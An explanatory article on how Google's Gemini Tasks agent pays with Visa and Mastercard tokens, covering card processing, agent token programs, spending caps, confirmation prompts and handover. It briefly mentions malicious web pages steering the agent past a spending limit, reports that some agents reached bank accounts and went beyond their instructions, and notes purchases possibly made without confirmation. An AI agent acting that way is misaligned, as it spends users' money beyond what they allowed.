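# Gemini Tasks purchases with Visa and Mastercard tokens: authorization, spending limits and liability

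## What Google launched and how a card payment works

Gemini Tasks is a mode of Google's AI assistant, Gemini, that carries out errands. A user can ask it to book a car service, search old bills or buy a phone charger, and it works through the steps on websites, in connected apps and over the telephone. On 17 November 2026, Google announced that Gemini Tasks can also pay. It pays through Google Pay with payment tokens, which are substitute numbers for a customer's Visa, Mastercard or American Express card.

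In an agent purchase, software chooses the item, completes the checkout, or both, on a person's behalf. The designers of the card payment system assumed that the cardholder would do the buying, so these purchases don't fit it well. Banks and merchants have long-established procedures for a stolen card or a parcel that never arrives, but it is less clear what should happen when a customer gives an assistant permission to shop and it buys the wrong thing.

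### The launch of 17 November

Google announced the changes in a blog post, *Put Gemini to work for you* (2026), by Josh Woodward, the vice president responsible for Google Labs and the Gemini app. Tasks, previously limited to paying subscribers, became free in the US, Japan, South Korea, Canada, Australia and India, where it runs on a new model, Gemini 4 Hydrogen. At the same time, Google began releasing a second set of features, "starting in the U.S." The post does not itemize them, but *Gemini's $19.99 task mode goes free in 6 countries* (Rijo, 2026) lists four: phone calls to businesses, card payments, instructions by text message, and action on emails that the user forwards.

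Newsroom America's *Google's Gemini Can Now Book Appointments, Pay Bills and Order Groceries* (2026) summarizes the post, which covers payment briefly. Purchases use the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open protocol, started by Google, for proving that an agent had permission to pay. Google works with American Express, Mastercard and Visa to provide the tokens on "supported cards", though Rijo's subheading mentions only Mastercard and Visa. Users keep their card points, cashback and purchase protections. They can set a hard spending cap in advance, and Google designed Gemini to pause for confirmation before a critical step such as clicking "Buy". In Woodward's example, Gemini compared USB-C chargers, asked about wattage and color, checked out through Google Pay and found a discount code worth $10.

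Google had announced the product six months earlier, in May 2026, under the name Gemini Spark, as an agent that keeps working in the cloud around the clock. Engadget's *Google's Gemini Spark is an agentic AI assistant* reported that testers would get it first and US subscribers to AI Ultra, Google's most expensive plan, a week later. Google said Spark would "eventually" shop for its users, according to Android Authority's *Google announces Gemini Spark to quietly run your digital life for you*. In July Google extended Spark in the US from the $99.99-a-month Ultra plan to the $19.99 Pro plan, according to a PCMag passage quoted in APH Networks' *Google's Gemini Spark Agentic AI Assistant Now Rolling Out to More Users*. Pro subscribers in Australia got it after Google announced the expansion on 29 July in *Introducing Gemini Spark* (2026).

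Spark's name changed in October. Kerns (2026), in *Assigning tasks to Gemini just got a little easier*, described a new "Task" button on the mobile app's home screen and reported that the word Spark had disappeared from the interface. Google's help pages still used the old name on 24 October.

The November release lets the agent use a card that the customer has already stored with Google. Going by those October pages, Spark could already put items in a cart on a merchant's website. In *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks & workflows in Gemini Apps*, Google said that Gemini would ask for confirmation before making purchases. It also told users not to type payment details into the task thread, and warned that Gemini might stop and ask them to take control of the browser to enter those details themselves.

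### Where it works, and for whom

The free release of Tasks and the payment feature have different stated limits on availability. In late November, Google's *Meet Tasks in Gemini* described Tasks as free for users aged 18 and over in the six countries, and open to Pro and Ultra subscribers in "select countries" beyond them. Woodward announced 184 more markets on 3 December, according to Simons (2026) in *Gemini Tasks is now going global, but Europe has to wait*. Europe was not among them, though Woodward said Google hoped to add it next. Simons attributes the delay to European privacy rules, which looks like a guess, though a reasonable one.

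It is less clear where payments are available. Rijo's review of the conditions in Google's post found that calling is unavailable in Indiana, Louisiana, Minnesota, Montana and Nebraska, texting requires a US phone number, and email forwarding is described as "Starting in the U.S." Rijo notes that Google gives no location for payments, but still lists them among the features that begin in the US. This is the natural reading, since payments arrived with the "advanced features" that Google introduced there first, but it is an inference. Simons mentions purchases among the things Tasks can do, but does not say whether card payment was included when the mode expanded to the 184 new markets.

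On 23 November, Google's help center listed articles on task management, schedules, browser permissions and phone calls, but none with a title about paying in Tasks. The closest published conditions are for a different feature, a "Buy" button that appears beside some products in an ordinary Gemini chat. Google's *Get help with your shopping in Gemini Apps* says buyers must be 18 or over and use a personal Google Account, not a work, school or supervised one. They must also have the History setting on and have saved an address and a valid payment method. Excluded goods include alcohol, tobacco and anything else that requires an identity check.

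The rules for the "Buy" button do not reliably show whether a particular account can pay through Tasks. Both features pay through Google Pay, so their requirements may well be similar, but their availability differs by country. Google lists 21 countries and regions for shopping in Gemini chats, and the list does not include South Korea, one of the six places where Tasks first became free.

### An ordinary card payment

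Five parties take part in a typical online card payment: the customer, the merchant, the merchant's bank, the card network and the issuer, which is the bank that gave the customer the card. The card network, such as Visa or Mastercard, carries messages between the two banks and sets the rules that both must follow. Suppose the customer is buying a $30 charger.

1. The customer enters the card details on the merchant's checkout page and presses the button.
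2. The merchant sends the details and the amount to its own bank, usually by way of a payment processor, a company that handles the technical side.
3. The merchant's bank sends a request for approval over the network, which routes it to the issuer.
4. The issuer checks that the card is valid, that the customer has enough credit or money in the account, and that the payment does not look like fraud. It may ask the customer for a one-time code. Its yes or no goes back along the same route, normally within seconds.
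5. The merchant claims the money, often when it ships the goods. The network calculates what the banks owe one another, the issuer pays the merchant's bank, and the merchant's bank pays the merchant.

Approval in step 4 sets aside $30 of the customer's credit or balance so that the merchant can ship with some confidence. The money moves only in step 5, called settlement, which usually takes a few days. The banks and the network deduct their fees, so the merchant might receive about $29 of the $30 the customer owes. The final amount can differ from the approved one, for example when a grocer replaces an item that has run out.

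A merchant can cancel a sale before claiming the money, and the issuer then releases the amount it had set aside. After settlement, the merchant can send a refund. If the merchant refuses, the customer can dispute the charge with the issuer, which may then take the money back through the network in a forced reversal called a chargeback.

American Express often acts as both network and issuer, and frequently deals with the merchant directly, so one company fills roles that several companies fill in a Visa or Mastercard payment.

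Google is not one of the five. Google Wallet is an app that stores payment cards, loyalty cards, boarding passes, tickets and now receipts from purchases in Tasks. Google Pay passes a stored card to a merchant when the customer pays. PYMNTS's *Google's Agentic Wallet* calls Wallet the "credential vault" and Google Pay the layer that executes the purchase. Google's legal terms make roughly the same distinction, applying the Google Pay terms to payments and the general terms of service to loyalty cards, passes and other non-payment items. Google tells customers in *Pay on an app or website* that it "doesn't hold or process your funds". The money goes from bank to bank, as it would if the customer had typed in the card number.

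Google released Wallet for the iPhone in the US on the same day as Tasks. Rijo reports that the iPhone version collects receipts and package tracking but does not support tap-to-pay in shops. This hardly affects purchases in Tasks, because the agent pays online.

### When software presses the button

Most of the sequence stays the same when an agent makes the purchase. The merchant still needs approval, the issuer still gives or refuses it, and the banks still settle afterwards. Step 1 changes, and that affects what everyone later in the sequence can assume.

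In *Accept a payment via Google AI*, a guide for merchants, the payment processor Checkout.com explains that the customer first authorizes the purchase in Google Pay. Google's agent then sends the encrypted payment data directly to the merchant's server with a request to complete the order. This means a customer can agree to a purchase without visiting the merchant's checkout page. The guide covers purchases through Google's AI products generally, so the process in Tasks may differ.

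Merchants and issuers check online payments for fraud partly by looking at circumstances such as whether the customer has used the device and location before. Google runs each user's tasks on a virtual machine, which works like a separate computer in Google's data centers, so the browser that connects to the shop may have no connection with the customer's phone or laptop. According to the Checkout.com documentation, Google's request also includes risk signals about the customer, which the merchant can use in its own fraud checks. The merchant then relies on Google for some information it would otherwise observe itself.

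The word "authorization" has two meanings here. Banks use it for the issuer's decision in step 4. In ordinary speech, and in much of the law on card losses, it means the cardholder's permission. When people buy for themselves, the issuer rarely approves a purchase they didn't permit, except in cases of theft. With an agent, this can happen easily. The issuer sees a valid card, sufficient credit and a plausible merchant, and approves the $30. The approval request it receives ordinarily contains no list of the goods, let alone the customer's instructions to Gemini. If the customer asked for a 65-watt charger and the agent ordered a 20-watt one, every check in the five steps could still succeed. It is clearer to call the bank's decision "approval" and to keep "authorization" for what the customer allowed.

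Merchants may also refuse to sell to AI agents. Steele (2026), in *Gemini can now handle task requests for free*, notes that Amazon had blocked Meta's Muse assistant from shopping on its site and that United Airlines had announced restrictions on AI agents. Tasks may therefore be unable to buy from a given shop even when the user has a working card in Google Pay.

### The earlier "agentic checkout"

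Google had already let software complete purchases through a feature it calls agentic checkout, which grew out of price tracking in Google Shopping. In the original version, the customer chose an item and set a desired price. If the price fell to that level, Google sent a notification asking the customer to authorize the purchase, the payment method and the shipping address. The software then bought the item from the merchant's website.

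The feature worked only with selected merchants that accept Google Pay. In June 2026 Google offered it only in the US, and it could not handle promotional codes or loyalty rewards. By late October Google had added Australia, according to its help page, although a troubleshooting note on the same page still listed only the US.

The agent was to buy only if the final price was no higher than the total the customer had confirmed. If the price rose after that, the purchase failed and the customer paid nothing. For a wrong item, a late delivery or a return, Google told customers to contact the merchant.

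Under agentic checkout, the customer chose the product and set a maximum price before the software used the card, and the agent only carried out the checkout. Tasks can begin much earlier, with a request as loose as "find me a charger", and the software may compare products, suggest one and apply a discount code before it pays. A spending cap limits how much such a purchase can cost, but it doesn't ensure that the charger is the right one. Catching a wrong choice therefore depends largely on the pause before "Buy" and on how much Gemini shows the user at that moment.

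## Giving the agent a card: tokens in place of card numbers

A customer who types a card number into a shop's checkout page gives the shop most of what anyone would need to charge the card again. Giving the number to an AI agent carries the same risk, and a copy may also stay in the conversation history. Payment tokens reduce the risk by replacing the card number. Apple Pay popularized the technique in 2014 and Google's payment apps soon followed, so much of the process Gemini uses to pay with a token is over a decade old. More recently, Visa and Mastercard have added features for purchases made by software.

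### How the network makes a token

To create a token for a Visa or Mastercard card, Google has to ask the card network, which has to ask the issuer.

1. The customer adds a card in Google's app. Google sends the card details to the network's token service, along with information about the customer's account and device that helps the issuer judge the risk.
2. The network passes the request to the issuer, which checks that the card is active and decides whether the person adding it is likely to be the cardholder. If it has doubts, it asks for proof, usually a one-time code sent to the customer's phone or an approval in the bank's own app.
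3. Once the issuer agrees, the network generates a substitute number. The token looks like a card number, down to the final check digit, so merchants' systems can handle it much as they handle any other card. The network keeps a protected record of which card the token stands for, and of which device, merchant or app may use it.
4. The network delivers the token to Google or to the customer's phone, with a means of producing the one-time codes that payments will need.

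The second step matters most for security. A thief who has bought a stolen card number may try to load it into a wallet on a different phone, and if the issuer approves this, the thief gets a valid token. This happened in Apple Pay's first months, when some American banks did little checking.

Issuers have wide discretion to refuse a card at this stage, even one that works elsewhere. The Google Pay terms for cards sold under the brand of Coles, an Australian supermarket chain, let the issuer reject a card without giving a reason. The grounds they list include failed authentication, an unresolved default, a suspended account and fraud prevention.

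Saving a card to a Google Account does not always produce a token. Google can also store the actual card number and pass it to merchants in encrypted form. According to Google's *Frequently Asked Questions* for developers, Google Pay "may return cards or network tokens", so a merchant that accepts Google Pay has to handle both.

### How a token pays for a charger

Suppose Gemini buys the $30 charger with a token. Google sends the merchant the token and a one-time cryptographic code, often called a cryptogram, which is calculated from a secret key and data specific to the payment. A phone can calculate the code for a token stored on it, while a company that keeps the token on its servers can request a new code from the card network for each payment.

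The merchant sends the token and the code to its bank, which forwards them to the network. The network recognizes the number as a token, then checks the code and whether the token came from a place where it is allowed to be used. It then looks up the real card number and sends the issuer an approval request marked as a token payment. The issuer checks the account as usual. The issuer's answer goes back with the token in place of the card number, so neither the merchant nor its bank needs the real number.

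For a refund, the merchant sends the money to the token, and the network directs it to the card. The merchant can usually see the last four digits of the real card, which lets customers recognize the card on a receipt.

American Express runs its own token service. Since it is often the issuer as well as the network, the request to create a token may never leave the company.

Encryption protects a card number differently from tokenization. Anyone with the right key can recover an encrypted card number, but a thief cannot calculate a card number from a token, because the two have no mathematical relationship and are linked only by the network's record. Google tells users of agentic checkout, its earlier automated purchase feature, that it encrypts their payment information, but this does not establish whether the merchant or its payment processor ends up with a token or a card number.

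### What a thief can do with a stolen token

A thief with a stolen card number, expiry date and security code can try them at thousands of online shops or sell them to someone who will. The number stays usable until the issuer notices the theft or the customer reports it. The customer then has to wait for a new card and update every subscription that used the old one.

A token stolen from a merchant's database is much less useful to a thief than a stolen card number. The network should refuse the token at other merchants if it is tied to that one, and from other devices if it is tied to a phone. The thief also needs a valid code for the next payment, because the code stored with the last one has already been used. If the issuer or network cancels the token, the card and its other tokens still work.

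One exception is that a merchant with permission to charge a customer repeatedly, such as for a subscription, can often do so without a new code each time. If the token is restricted to that merchant, a thief could still do little with it elsewhere, but the merchant itself could overcharge the customer.

A token protects the card number but not the customer's Google Account, which is the larger gap. Someone who takes over that account, or gets Gemini to buy something the customer never wanted, does not need to steal the token, because Google's systems would produce a genuine code for the payment and every check described above would succeed.

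### What Visa and Mastercard add for agents

An ordinary token can show that a payment came from a particular phone or merchant, but it was not designed to show that software chose the goods. American Banker's *What banks need to know about Google's AI agent protocol* explains that the other parties need to verify that the agent is what it claims to be, is acting for the consumer, and has the authority to do so. It lists Visa and Mastercard among the first to write rules for payments by agents.

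Mastercard announced Agent Pay and Visa announced Visa Intelligent Commerce at the end of April 2025. The programs differ in technical details, but both build on the networks' existing token services and add roughly the same four things.

The first is registration, which means the company that runs an agent has to enroll with the network before the agent can pay through the program. This gives the network a known company to hold responsible and to cut off if things go wrong, but it is little evidence of how well the agent shops.

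Next, the network ties the token to the agent, creating what Mastercard calls an "agentic token". A customer who uses the same card with two assistants would have a separate token for each, and could withdraw permission from one without affecting the other or replacing the card. Both networks promote passkeys, which let cardholders confirm their agreement with the fingerprint, face or PIN that unlocks their phone.

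In Visa's design, the agent also sends the customer's instructions, such as a maximum amount, with the payment, and Visa can compare them with the purchase the agent is trying to make. Such a limit is stronger than one that exists only in the agent's software, because a faulty or manipulated agent cannot ignore it, but it is still a crude description of what the customer wanted. Mastercard's Verifiable Intent, a signed format separate from the token, records the customer's instructions more fully.

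Finally, the networks send signals about the agent. Mastercard designed Agent Pay so that issuers and merchants can tell when an agent is making a purchase. Visa asks agents to share information about the purchase, which it can use to enforce the customer's limits and help resolve disputes. These signals could change how an issuer judges a purchase, because one made from a data center at three in the morning looks suspicious unless the issuer knows that the customer's registered agent is shopping.

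Merchants block a lot of automated traffic and cannot easily tell a customer's agent from a program that copies prices. In October 2025 Visa introduced the Trusted Agent Protocol, in which an approved agent adds a cryptographic signature to its requests to a website. The merchant can check the signature before deciding whether to let the agent in, but is not required to.

### Which tokens Google uses

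Google has not said publicly whether Gemini Tasks uses Visa Intelligent Commerce, Mastercard Agent Pay, or the tokens Google Pay already used. Accounts of its announcement refer to "digital tokens" on "supported cards" but do not name either program or list the cards.

Newsroom America listed Visa, Mastercard and American Express together, but AlternativeTo's *Google Gemini can now handle real-world tasks* (2026) and Owen's *What free Gemini Tasks means for your workday* (2026) both say American Express support would come "soon", after Mastercard and Visa. This fits the subheading of Rijo's article, which named only two networks. American Express customers probably should not have counted on the feature working at launch.

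Documents for merchants show only part of how Google's agents pay. *Google Agentic Commerce integration*, a guide that the payment processor Adyen last updated in June 2026, covers purchases that begin in Gemini or in AI Mode, the conversational version of Google Search. When the shopper chooses Google Pay, Google's agent creates what Adyen calls an "encrypted token" and sends it to the merchant's server. The merchant must forward the token to Adyen without opening it.

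Here "token" means the encrypted package that the merchant receives, which does not necessarily contain a payment token. Adyen lists two possible contents. `CRYPTOGRAM_3DS` is a token from an Android device with a one-time code, and `PAN_ONLY` is the card number itself (PAN stands for "primary account number").

With the Android token, the issuer can become responsible for certain fraud losses that the merchant would otherwise bear. According to Adyen, this liability shift applies to all eligible Mastercard tokens, while Visa excludes some high-risk businesses, including money transfer, gambling and cryptocurrency. The shift never applies to a payment made with the plain card number.

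Tasks may not work in exactly this way. Adyen's method requires the merchant to support the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a standard that lets Google's agent exchange order details directly with a merchant's server. According to AlternativeTo, Google said UCP would come to purchases in Gemini "next", to make checkout faster. If so, Tasks started with another method, possibly one in which the agent works through the merchant's ordinary web page.

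It is also unclear where the token is kept. Adyen's guide refers to Android device tokens, but Tasks runs on a computer in Google's data centers. The customer's phone might supply the code when the customer approves the purchase, or Google might hold a token on its own servers and get codes from the network. The second arrangement would suit iPhone owners better, since Google Wallet on the iPhone does not support tap-to-pay and so has less reason to keep a device token there. It would also be more like the networks' agent programs, but neither point is conclusive.

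Other evidence suggests that Google is keeping its existing system. After its 2026 developer conference, Google told merchants that their current Google Pay systems and merchant IDs would also work for AI-powered shopping. This makes adoption easier for shops and is consistent with ordinary tokens, but Google could also send a new kind of token through the same connection.

The charge may look the same to the customer with either kind of token, but the issuing bank may see a difference. With a token from one of the agent programs, the bank could learn that software made the purchase and perhaps what limit the customer set, whereas with an ordinary Google Pay token it might see only another Google Pay purchase.

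### JPMorgan's block on agents with card numbers

On 13 November 2026, four days before Google's launch, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that JPMorgan Chase was blocking AI agents from shopping with credit card numbers that its customers had given them. PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026) summarizes the report and adds that agents were already using cards from Bank of America, Capital One and Citigroup.

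A month earlier, on 13 October, the bank's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said that JPMorgan was preventing outside agents from logging in to customers' accounts or acting on them. *‘You don’t want rogue agents’* (Hong, 2026) reports that he cited security risks. The news site Axios then reported that some agents had reached customer accounts and appeared to go beyond their instructions. *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (EconoTimes, 2026) notes that Reuters could not immediately verify this.

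The October block concerned bank logins, which can let someone move money out of an account. The November block concerned card purchases, where the possible damage is smaller and customers have established ways to dispute a charge. Dimon's security argument about logins partly applies to cards, because an agent with a card number can also exceed its instructions or expose the number to others. But his remarks about logins may not be JPMorgan's full reasoning on cards.

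*Banks warn AI shopping agents could increase risk of scams, fraud* (Revell, 2026) describes a September warning from a coalition of global banks that shopping agents could expose card details and weaken payment security. The banks also feared that the technology would develop faster than consumer protections and industry standards. Banks have an interest in making this argument, since agents from technology companies could come between them and their customers, but the technical point about card numbers is sound.

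It is unclear whether JPMorgan's block affects tokenized purchases through Google Pay. The block reportedly applies when the customer gave the agent a card number. In a tokenized purchase, the customer adds the card to Google Pay, the issuer approves the token, and the merchant never receives the card number, so the block would seem not to apply. JPMorgan could also tell the two kinds of purchase apart, because the approval request for a token payment identifies it as one.

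This reading is based on a short description of the policy, however, and a bank may also refuse a payment because it looks automated. A Chase customer may want to ask the bank, or try a small purchase, before relying on Tasks for something urgent.

### Choosing how the agent pays

In a PYMNTS Intelligence survey, 52 percent of consumers wanted to choose the payment method themselves for a $300 purchase arranged by an agent. A customer has three main options besides giving the agent a card number, which has few advantages.

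A tokenized card through Google Pay is probably the best default where it works. The shop doesn't get the card number, the issuer has had a chance to check the cardholder, and the customer can remove the card from Google without needing a new one. However, it only works if the card, the customer's location and the merchant are all suitable.

PayPal users in the US may need to add a card first. Google stopped supporting linked PayPal virtual cards there in June 2025 and recommends having at least one card in the Google Account. Customers can also pay for some Gemini purchases in installments through outside lenders. This step is not suited to an agent, because the customer has to choose a plan on the merchant's site and accept the lender's terms.

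The second option is to use a card that a shop already has on file. Gemini can sign in to some websites with passwords saved in Google Password Manager, and an agent could then order with the stored card. This may work at shops that don't accept Google Pay, and it keeps the customer's loyalty account and delivery preferences. Many large retailers have replaced stored card numbers with tokens of their own, so the card may also be well protected.

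But signing in may also let the agent see past orders and home addresses, choose among several saved cards, or start a subscription. The issuer sees a familiar customer at a familiar shop and has no sign that software placed the order. Owen argues that the real decision for users, now that Tasks is free, is which accounts to connect. That seems right, and a shop account with a saved card deserves more thought than most.

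The third option is a virtual card, a separate card number that a bank or payment company issues for online use. Depending on the provider, the customer can set a spending limit, restrict the card to one merchant, or have it close after a single purchase. Unlike a token, a virtual card number works in an ordinary checkout form without a one-time cryptographic code. A thief can therefore try to use it, but only within the limits the customer has set.

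Its main advantage is that the provider enforces those limits when it decides whether to approve the charge. If an agent misunderstands a request or a malicious web page deceives it, the provider will still decline a $400 order on a card with a $40 limit. The limit should leave room for tax, shipping and small changes in the final amount, since a $30 limit on a $30 charger may well cause the payment to fail.

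The payment company Stripe completes agents' purchases with a one-time virtual card. Merchants told the *Journal* that these count as commercial cards, which cost them more to accept, according to PYMNTS. Customers may not see this cost, but a shop with thin margins may prefer not to take the cards. Customers may also want to check whether purchases on the virtual card earn the usual rewards, and what happens to a refund that arrives after the card has closed.

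## Setting a spending cap and confirming the purchase

To limit spending in Gemini Tasks, the user relies on a spending cap in Google's own product, the wording of the request and the confirmation before a purchase. With a virtual card, a bank or payment company enforces the customer's limit.

### Connecting Google Pay and stating the errand

The user first needs a card in Google Pay. When someone buys through the "Buy" button in an ordinary Gemini chat, Google fills in the payment method and shipping address from Google Pay, and Tasks probably does the same. Users may want to check both before the first purchase, because an old address is easy to miss when it is filled in automatically.

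Setting up payments is easy to confuse with linking Google Wallet to Gemini, which adults in the US have been able to do since September. The link lets Gemini read their boarding passes and loyalty cards. If they also connect their bank accounts through Plaid, a company that passes financial data between apps, Gemini can analyze their spending. Sood (2026), in *Gemini can now dig into your Google Wallet to analyze your spending*, reports that Gemini can't make purchases through this link. Connecting Wallet this way therefore doesn't turn on payments, and disconnecting it may not turn them off.

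To start a task, the user switches the toggle above the prompt bar from Chat to Task and types a request. "Buy me a charger" leaves nearly every choice to Gemini, so a more specific request is safer. For example, "Buy a 65-watt USB-C charger for no more than $40, including tax and shipping" gives Gemini criteria to check its choice against, and the user has a record of the request if the wrong item arrives.

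*Google launches AP2 that shops on users' behalf with spending limits* (Mishra, 2026) describes a more structured way to state such conditions, which Google presented at its developer conference in May. The limits in AP2, Google's payment protocol, include the brands and products a user wants. Accounts of the November launch mention only a limit on the amount, so users of Tasks may have to put a brand or a wattage in the request itself, where Gemini has to interpret it.

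If the errand involves a website, the user next gives Gemini permission to browse. Under the procedure Google described in October, before the payment feature arrived, Chrome asks for permission the first time Gemini needs to browse on a given device. Gemini then asks for confirmation at the start of every task that involves browsing. Google advises users to review the plan at this point and check that Gemini has understood the request, while a mistake such as a misread wattage can still be corrected at no cost.

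### What the cap covers

Newsroom America describes a "hard spending cap" that users can set "upfront", and Steele calls it a budget. Both say users "can" set one, which suggests it is optional. Without a cap, the main checks on the price would be the confirmation step and the card's credit limit.

Neither account explains whether the cap applies to one purchase, one task or a period such as a month. Google's October help page doesn't mention a cap at all. The difference matters as soon as Gemini buys more than one thing. Suppose the cap is $40 and a charger costs $37.89 with tax:

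- If the cap applies to each purchase, Gemini could order two chargers separately, for $75.78, without exceeding it.
- If it applies to each task, the second order should fail, but a new task would start with another $40. In October Google allowed up to 15 tasks to run at once, so the user could in principle face $600 of purchases at the same time.
- If it applies to each month, the second charger should fail whichever task it belongs to.

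A limit that the user sets "upfront" sounds most like a limit on one task, though it could also be a general setting. Robinhood, a financial services company, is clearer about its limit. Fortune (2026) reported in May that Robinhood gives a customer's agent its own virtual card with an optional monthly spending cap. A monthly cap protects better against a string of small mistakes, but a per-task cap can be much tighter because the user knows roughly what the item should cost.

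It is also unclear whether the cap includes tax, shipping and tips. A spending cap would naturally cover the full amount charged to the card, but Google's price-tracking feature compared the user's target with the price of the item alone and added shipping and tax afterwards. Tips are harder to cap because some delivery services let the customer change the tip after ordering, and a check at checkout cannot catch a later increase.

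The launch accounts don't mention a maximum set by Google, so users can't tell from them whether Tasks can buy a $2,000 laptop, for example. Google may well have a maximum, since payment companies commonly limit transactions to control fraud, and the card issuer can decline a large purchase in any case.

A spending cap does not limit subscriptions well. A service that costs $9.99 a month passes a $40 cap on the day the user signs up, but costs $119.88 over a year. A free trial passes any cap, because the first charge is zero. After signup, the merchant normally charges the card without going through Gemini, so a cap that Gemini checks at checkout would not stop the renewals. Google could count a year's payments against the cap or refuse to start subscriptions, but neither account of the launch explains how Tasks treats them. Until Google explains this, users have good reason to start subscriptions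 themselves.

### Who or what enforces the cap

Google could enforce a spending cap in two ways. It could include the cap in the AI model's instructions. The model would usually stay within it, but it might overlook a shipping charge, or text on a malicious web page might cause it to apply a different limit. Alternatively, an ordinary program could compare the total with the cap and withhold the payment token if the total is too high, as a virtual card provider declines a charge over the card's limit.

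The word "hard" suggests that an ordinary program enforces the cap, which would be the sensible design, but the published descriptions don't confirm this. Even a program needs a reliable total. If the merchant's server sends the order details directly, the program can use the merchant's own figure. If Gemini is working through an ordinary web page, the program may have to rely on a number that the model has read from the screen, and a misreading could get past the check.

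AP2 allows the cap to be included in a signed record that other parties to the payment can check, which would make enforcement depend less on Gemini. Whether the user can type in a limit does not determine how far Tasks uses this part of the protocol.

### What a $40 cap can catch

Suppose the cap covers everything the user pays for one order. The user asks for a 65-watt charger and sets the cap at $40. Gemini finds one for $34.99 plus $2.90 in tax. The total of $37.89 is under the cap, so the purchase can go ahead.

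The merchant then adds $5.99 for shipping, bringing the total to $43.88. This exceeds the $40 cap, so the purchase should stop. Gemini could look for a cheaper shop or ask the user to raise the limit. If the cap covered only the item's price, the order would go through and the user would pay $3.88 more than the limit they had set.

If Gemini picks a 20-watt charger that also costs $34.99 and ships free, the total is again $37.89. The purchase passes, even though the charger is too weak for the user's laptop. The cap has worked as intended, because it only limits how much Gemini can spend on a mistake. A lower cap wouldn't help much, since weak chargers tend to be cheaper than powerful ones.

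A cap set far above the expected price also gives little protection. With a limit of $200, Gemini could buy a $150 charger, or five cheap ones. For a single item, a margin of a few dollars over the expected total is reasonable, as with a virtual card. A cap this tight will sometimes stop a purchase that the user would have accepted, but being asked again about a $3.88 difference is a minor inconvenience, and the cap also blocks much larger overcharges.

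### Answering questions and confirming

Before making a purchase, Gemini may ask for details, as it did about wattage and color in Woodward's example. These questions are the best protection against the 20-watt mistake because the answers narrow the choice before Gemini fills a cart. But Gemini may not detect that a detail is missing, so it is safer for a user buying a charger for a particular laptop to say so without being asked.

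The user confirms the purchase when Gemini is ready to buy. According to Steele, Gemini also needs human approval before giving out payment or private account information. Google has published more detailed steps for ordinary Gemini chats, where the user selects "Buy", reviews the order with the card and address already filled in, and then selects "Pay with GPay". The confirmation in Tasks may look different, and the launch accounts don't list what it shows.

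A confirmation prompt that reads "Buy this charger for $37.89?" lets the user check the price but not the wattage. A good prompt would also show the exact model, seller, delivery date and return conditions, and include anything that differs from the request. If details are missing, the user can open the task and look at the merchant's page before answering.

Google has been inconsistent about whether Gemini always asks for confirmation before making a purchase. When it announced the product in May as Gemini Spark, Google promised that "high-stakes actions" such as spending money would not happen automatically (Brown, 2026, *Gemini Spark is a 'proactive' AI agent to manage your Gmail*). But Android Authority described a leaked onboarding screen that warned of purchases without confirmation in some situations. By October, Google's help page listed purchases among the actions for which Gemini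 "is designed to ask" for confirmation, but added that its safeguards don't guarantee protection against all risks.

Most likely, confirmation is the normal behavior and the warning covers cases where it fails. For example, the model may not recognize that a button labeled "Continue" places an order. The warning could also have referred to an option for automatic purchases that Google was considering. The October page doesn't describe a way to turn off purchase confirmation, and the November accounts don't mention one. For now, it seems best to expect confirmation every time but not rely on it completely.

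Scheduled tasks need more care. Google lets users schedule a task for a certain time or in response to an event, but warned in October that a user who is offline may be unable to stop an unintended action. It advised against scheduling tasks the user considers sensitive. If a user tells Gemini to "order more coffee when we run out" and confirmation fails, there may be nobody watching to stop the order. It is safer to have Gemini find the coffee on schedule and leave the purchase until the user is available.

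### When the price rises after approval

Prices can change between the user's approval and the agent's purchase. Google's earlier purchase feature, agentic checkout, capped the purchase at the total the user had confirmed. Google notified the user if a higher price made the purchase fail.

If the charger's total rises from $37.89 to $38.50 just after the user approves it, agentic checkout should cancel the order. A $40 cap alone would let the order through, and the user would pay 61 cents more than the total shown on the screen. Under that cap, the user could pay up to $2.11 more.

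The older rule is stricter because it holds the agent to a particular offer, whereas a cap sets the most the user would consider paying. A well-designed system would use both, rejecting anything above the cap before asking the user and asking again if the total went up after approval. Neither Newsroom America nor Steele reports whether Tasks asks again when the total goes up.

When the price dropped, agentic checkout also showed an estimated total with shipping and tax, separate from the user's target price. Someone with a $35 target would have been notified about the $34.99 charger but would also have seen the $5.99 shipping charge before agreeing to buy it. The Tasks confirmation screen would need to show the same full total to be as useful.

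On its help page, Google wrote in one place that a purchase fails if the price "changes significantly" and in another that it fails if the price goes up. Google probably meant the second version, because it is more specific and appears under the question about price changes.

### When Gemini hands back the last click

Rijo reports that Google acknowledges Gemini sometimes leaves the final click of a purchase to the user. The October help page gives some of the reasons. The user may have to enter payment details or a password, and a task in Google's remote browser stops when a website asks the user to sign in.

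To take over on a computer, the user opens the task's work panel, clicks "Remote browser" and then "Take over task". After completing the step, the user clicks "Go back to Gemini". For a purchase, the user may prefer to finish all the remaining steps, including the last click, before returning control.

The cap may not apply at this point. If Google enforces it by withholding a payment token, it cannot stop a payment made with a card number that the user types into the merchant's page. The user should therefore check the total as carefully as in any other online purchase, even if Gemini has already checked it.

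Handover is more awkward when a website blocks agents. If a shop blocks Gemini at the front page, Gemini has no cart to pass on, so the user gets at most a recommendation and has to start the purchase from the beginning. If the shop allows browsing but blocks automated checkout, Gemini may be able to hand over a full cart. The user may still be blocked after taking control of the remote browser, because the connection still comes from Google's data center. They may then have to open the shop in another browser, where the cart may be empty unless the shop has saved it to an account.

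Gemini can also work in the user's own Chrome browser on a desktop computer, where it has access to the sites the user has already signed in to, which should lead to fewer handovers. But the computer must stay awake with Chrome running. If the computer becomes unavailable, Gemini may move the task to the remote browser, and a task that began in a signed-in shop could then stop at a sign-in page while the user is away.

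Google said at the launch that it was working with major websites and security companies to help the web adapt to personal assistants. But shops have reasons to keep agents out, including fraud and the loss of direct contact with customers. Amazon's block on Meta's assistant shows that a large retailer may refuse an agent even when its user wants to buy something. For some time, agents will probably still commonly hand the final click back to the user.

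### How carefully people read approval requests

A confirmation prompt protects users only if they read it. Years of research on software permissions and security warnings suggests that people pay less attention to prompts they see often.

In *Trained to Accept?*, Böhme and Köpsell (2010) varied the wording and buttons of a consent request shown to 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. People were more likely to agree when the request looked like a software license agreement. Böhme and Köpsell concluded that years of clicking through such agreements had taught people to accept them blindly. Users may approve purchases just as automatically if the "Buy" confirmation looks like every other Gemini prompt.

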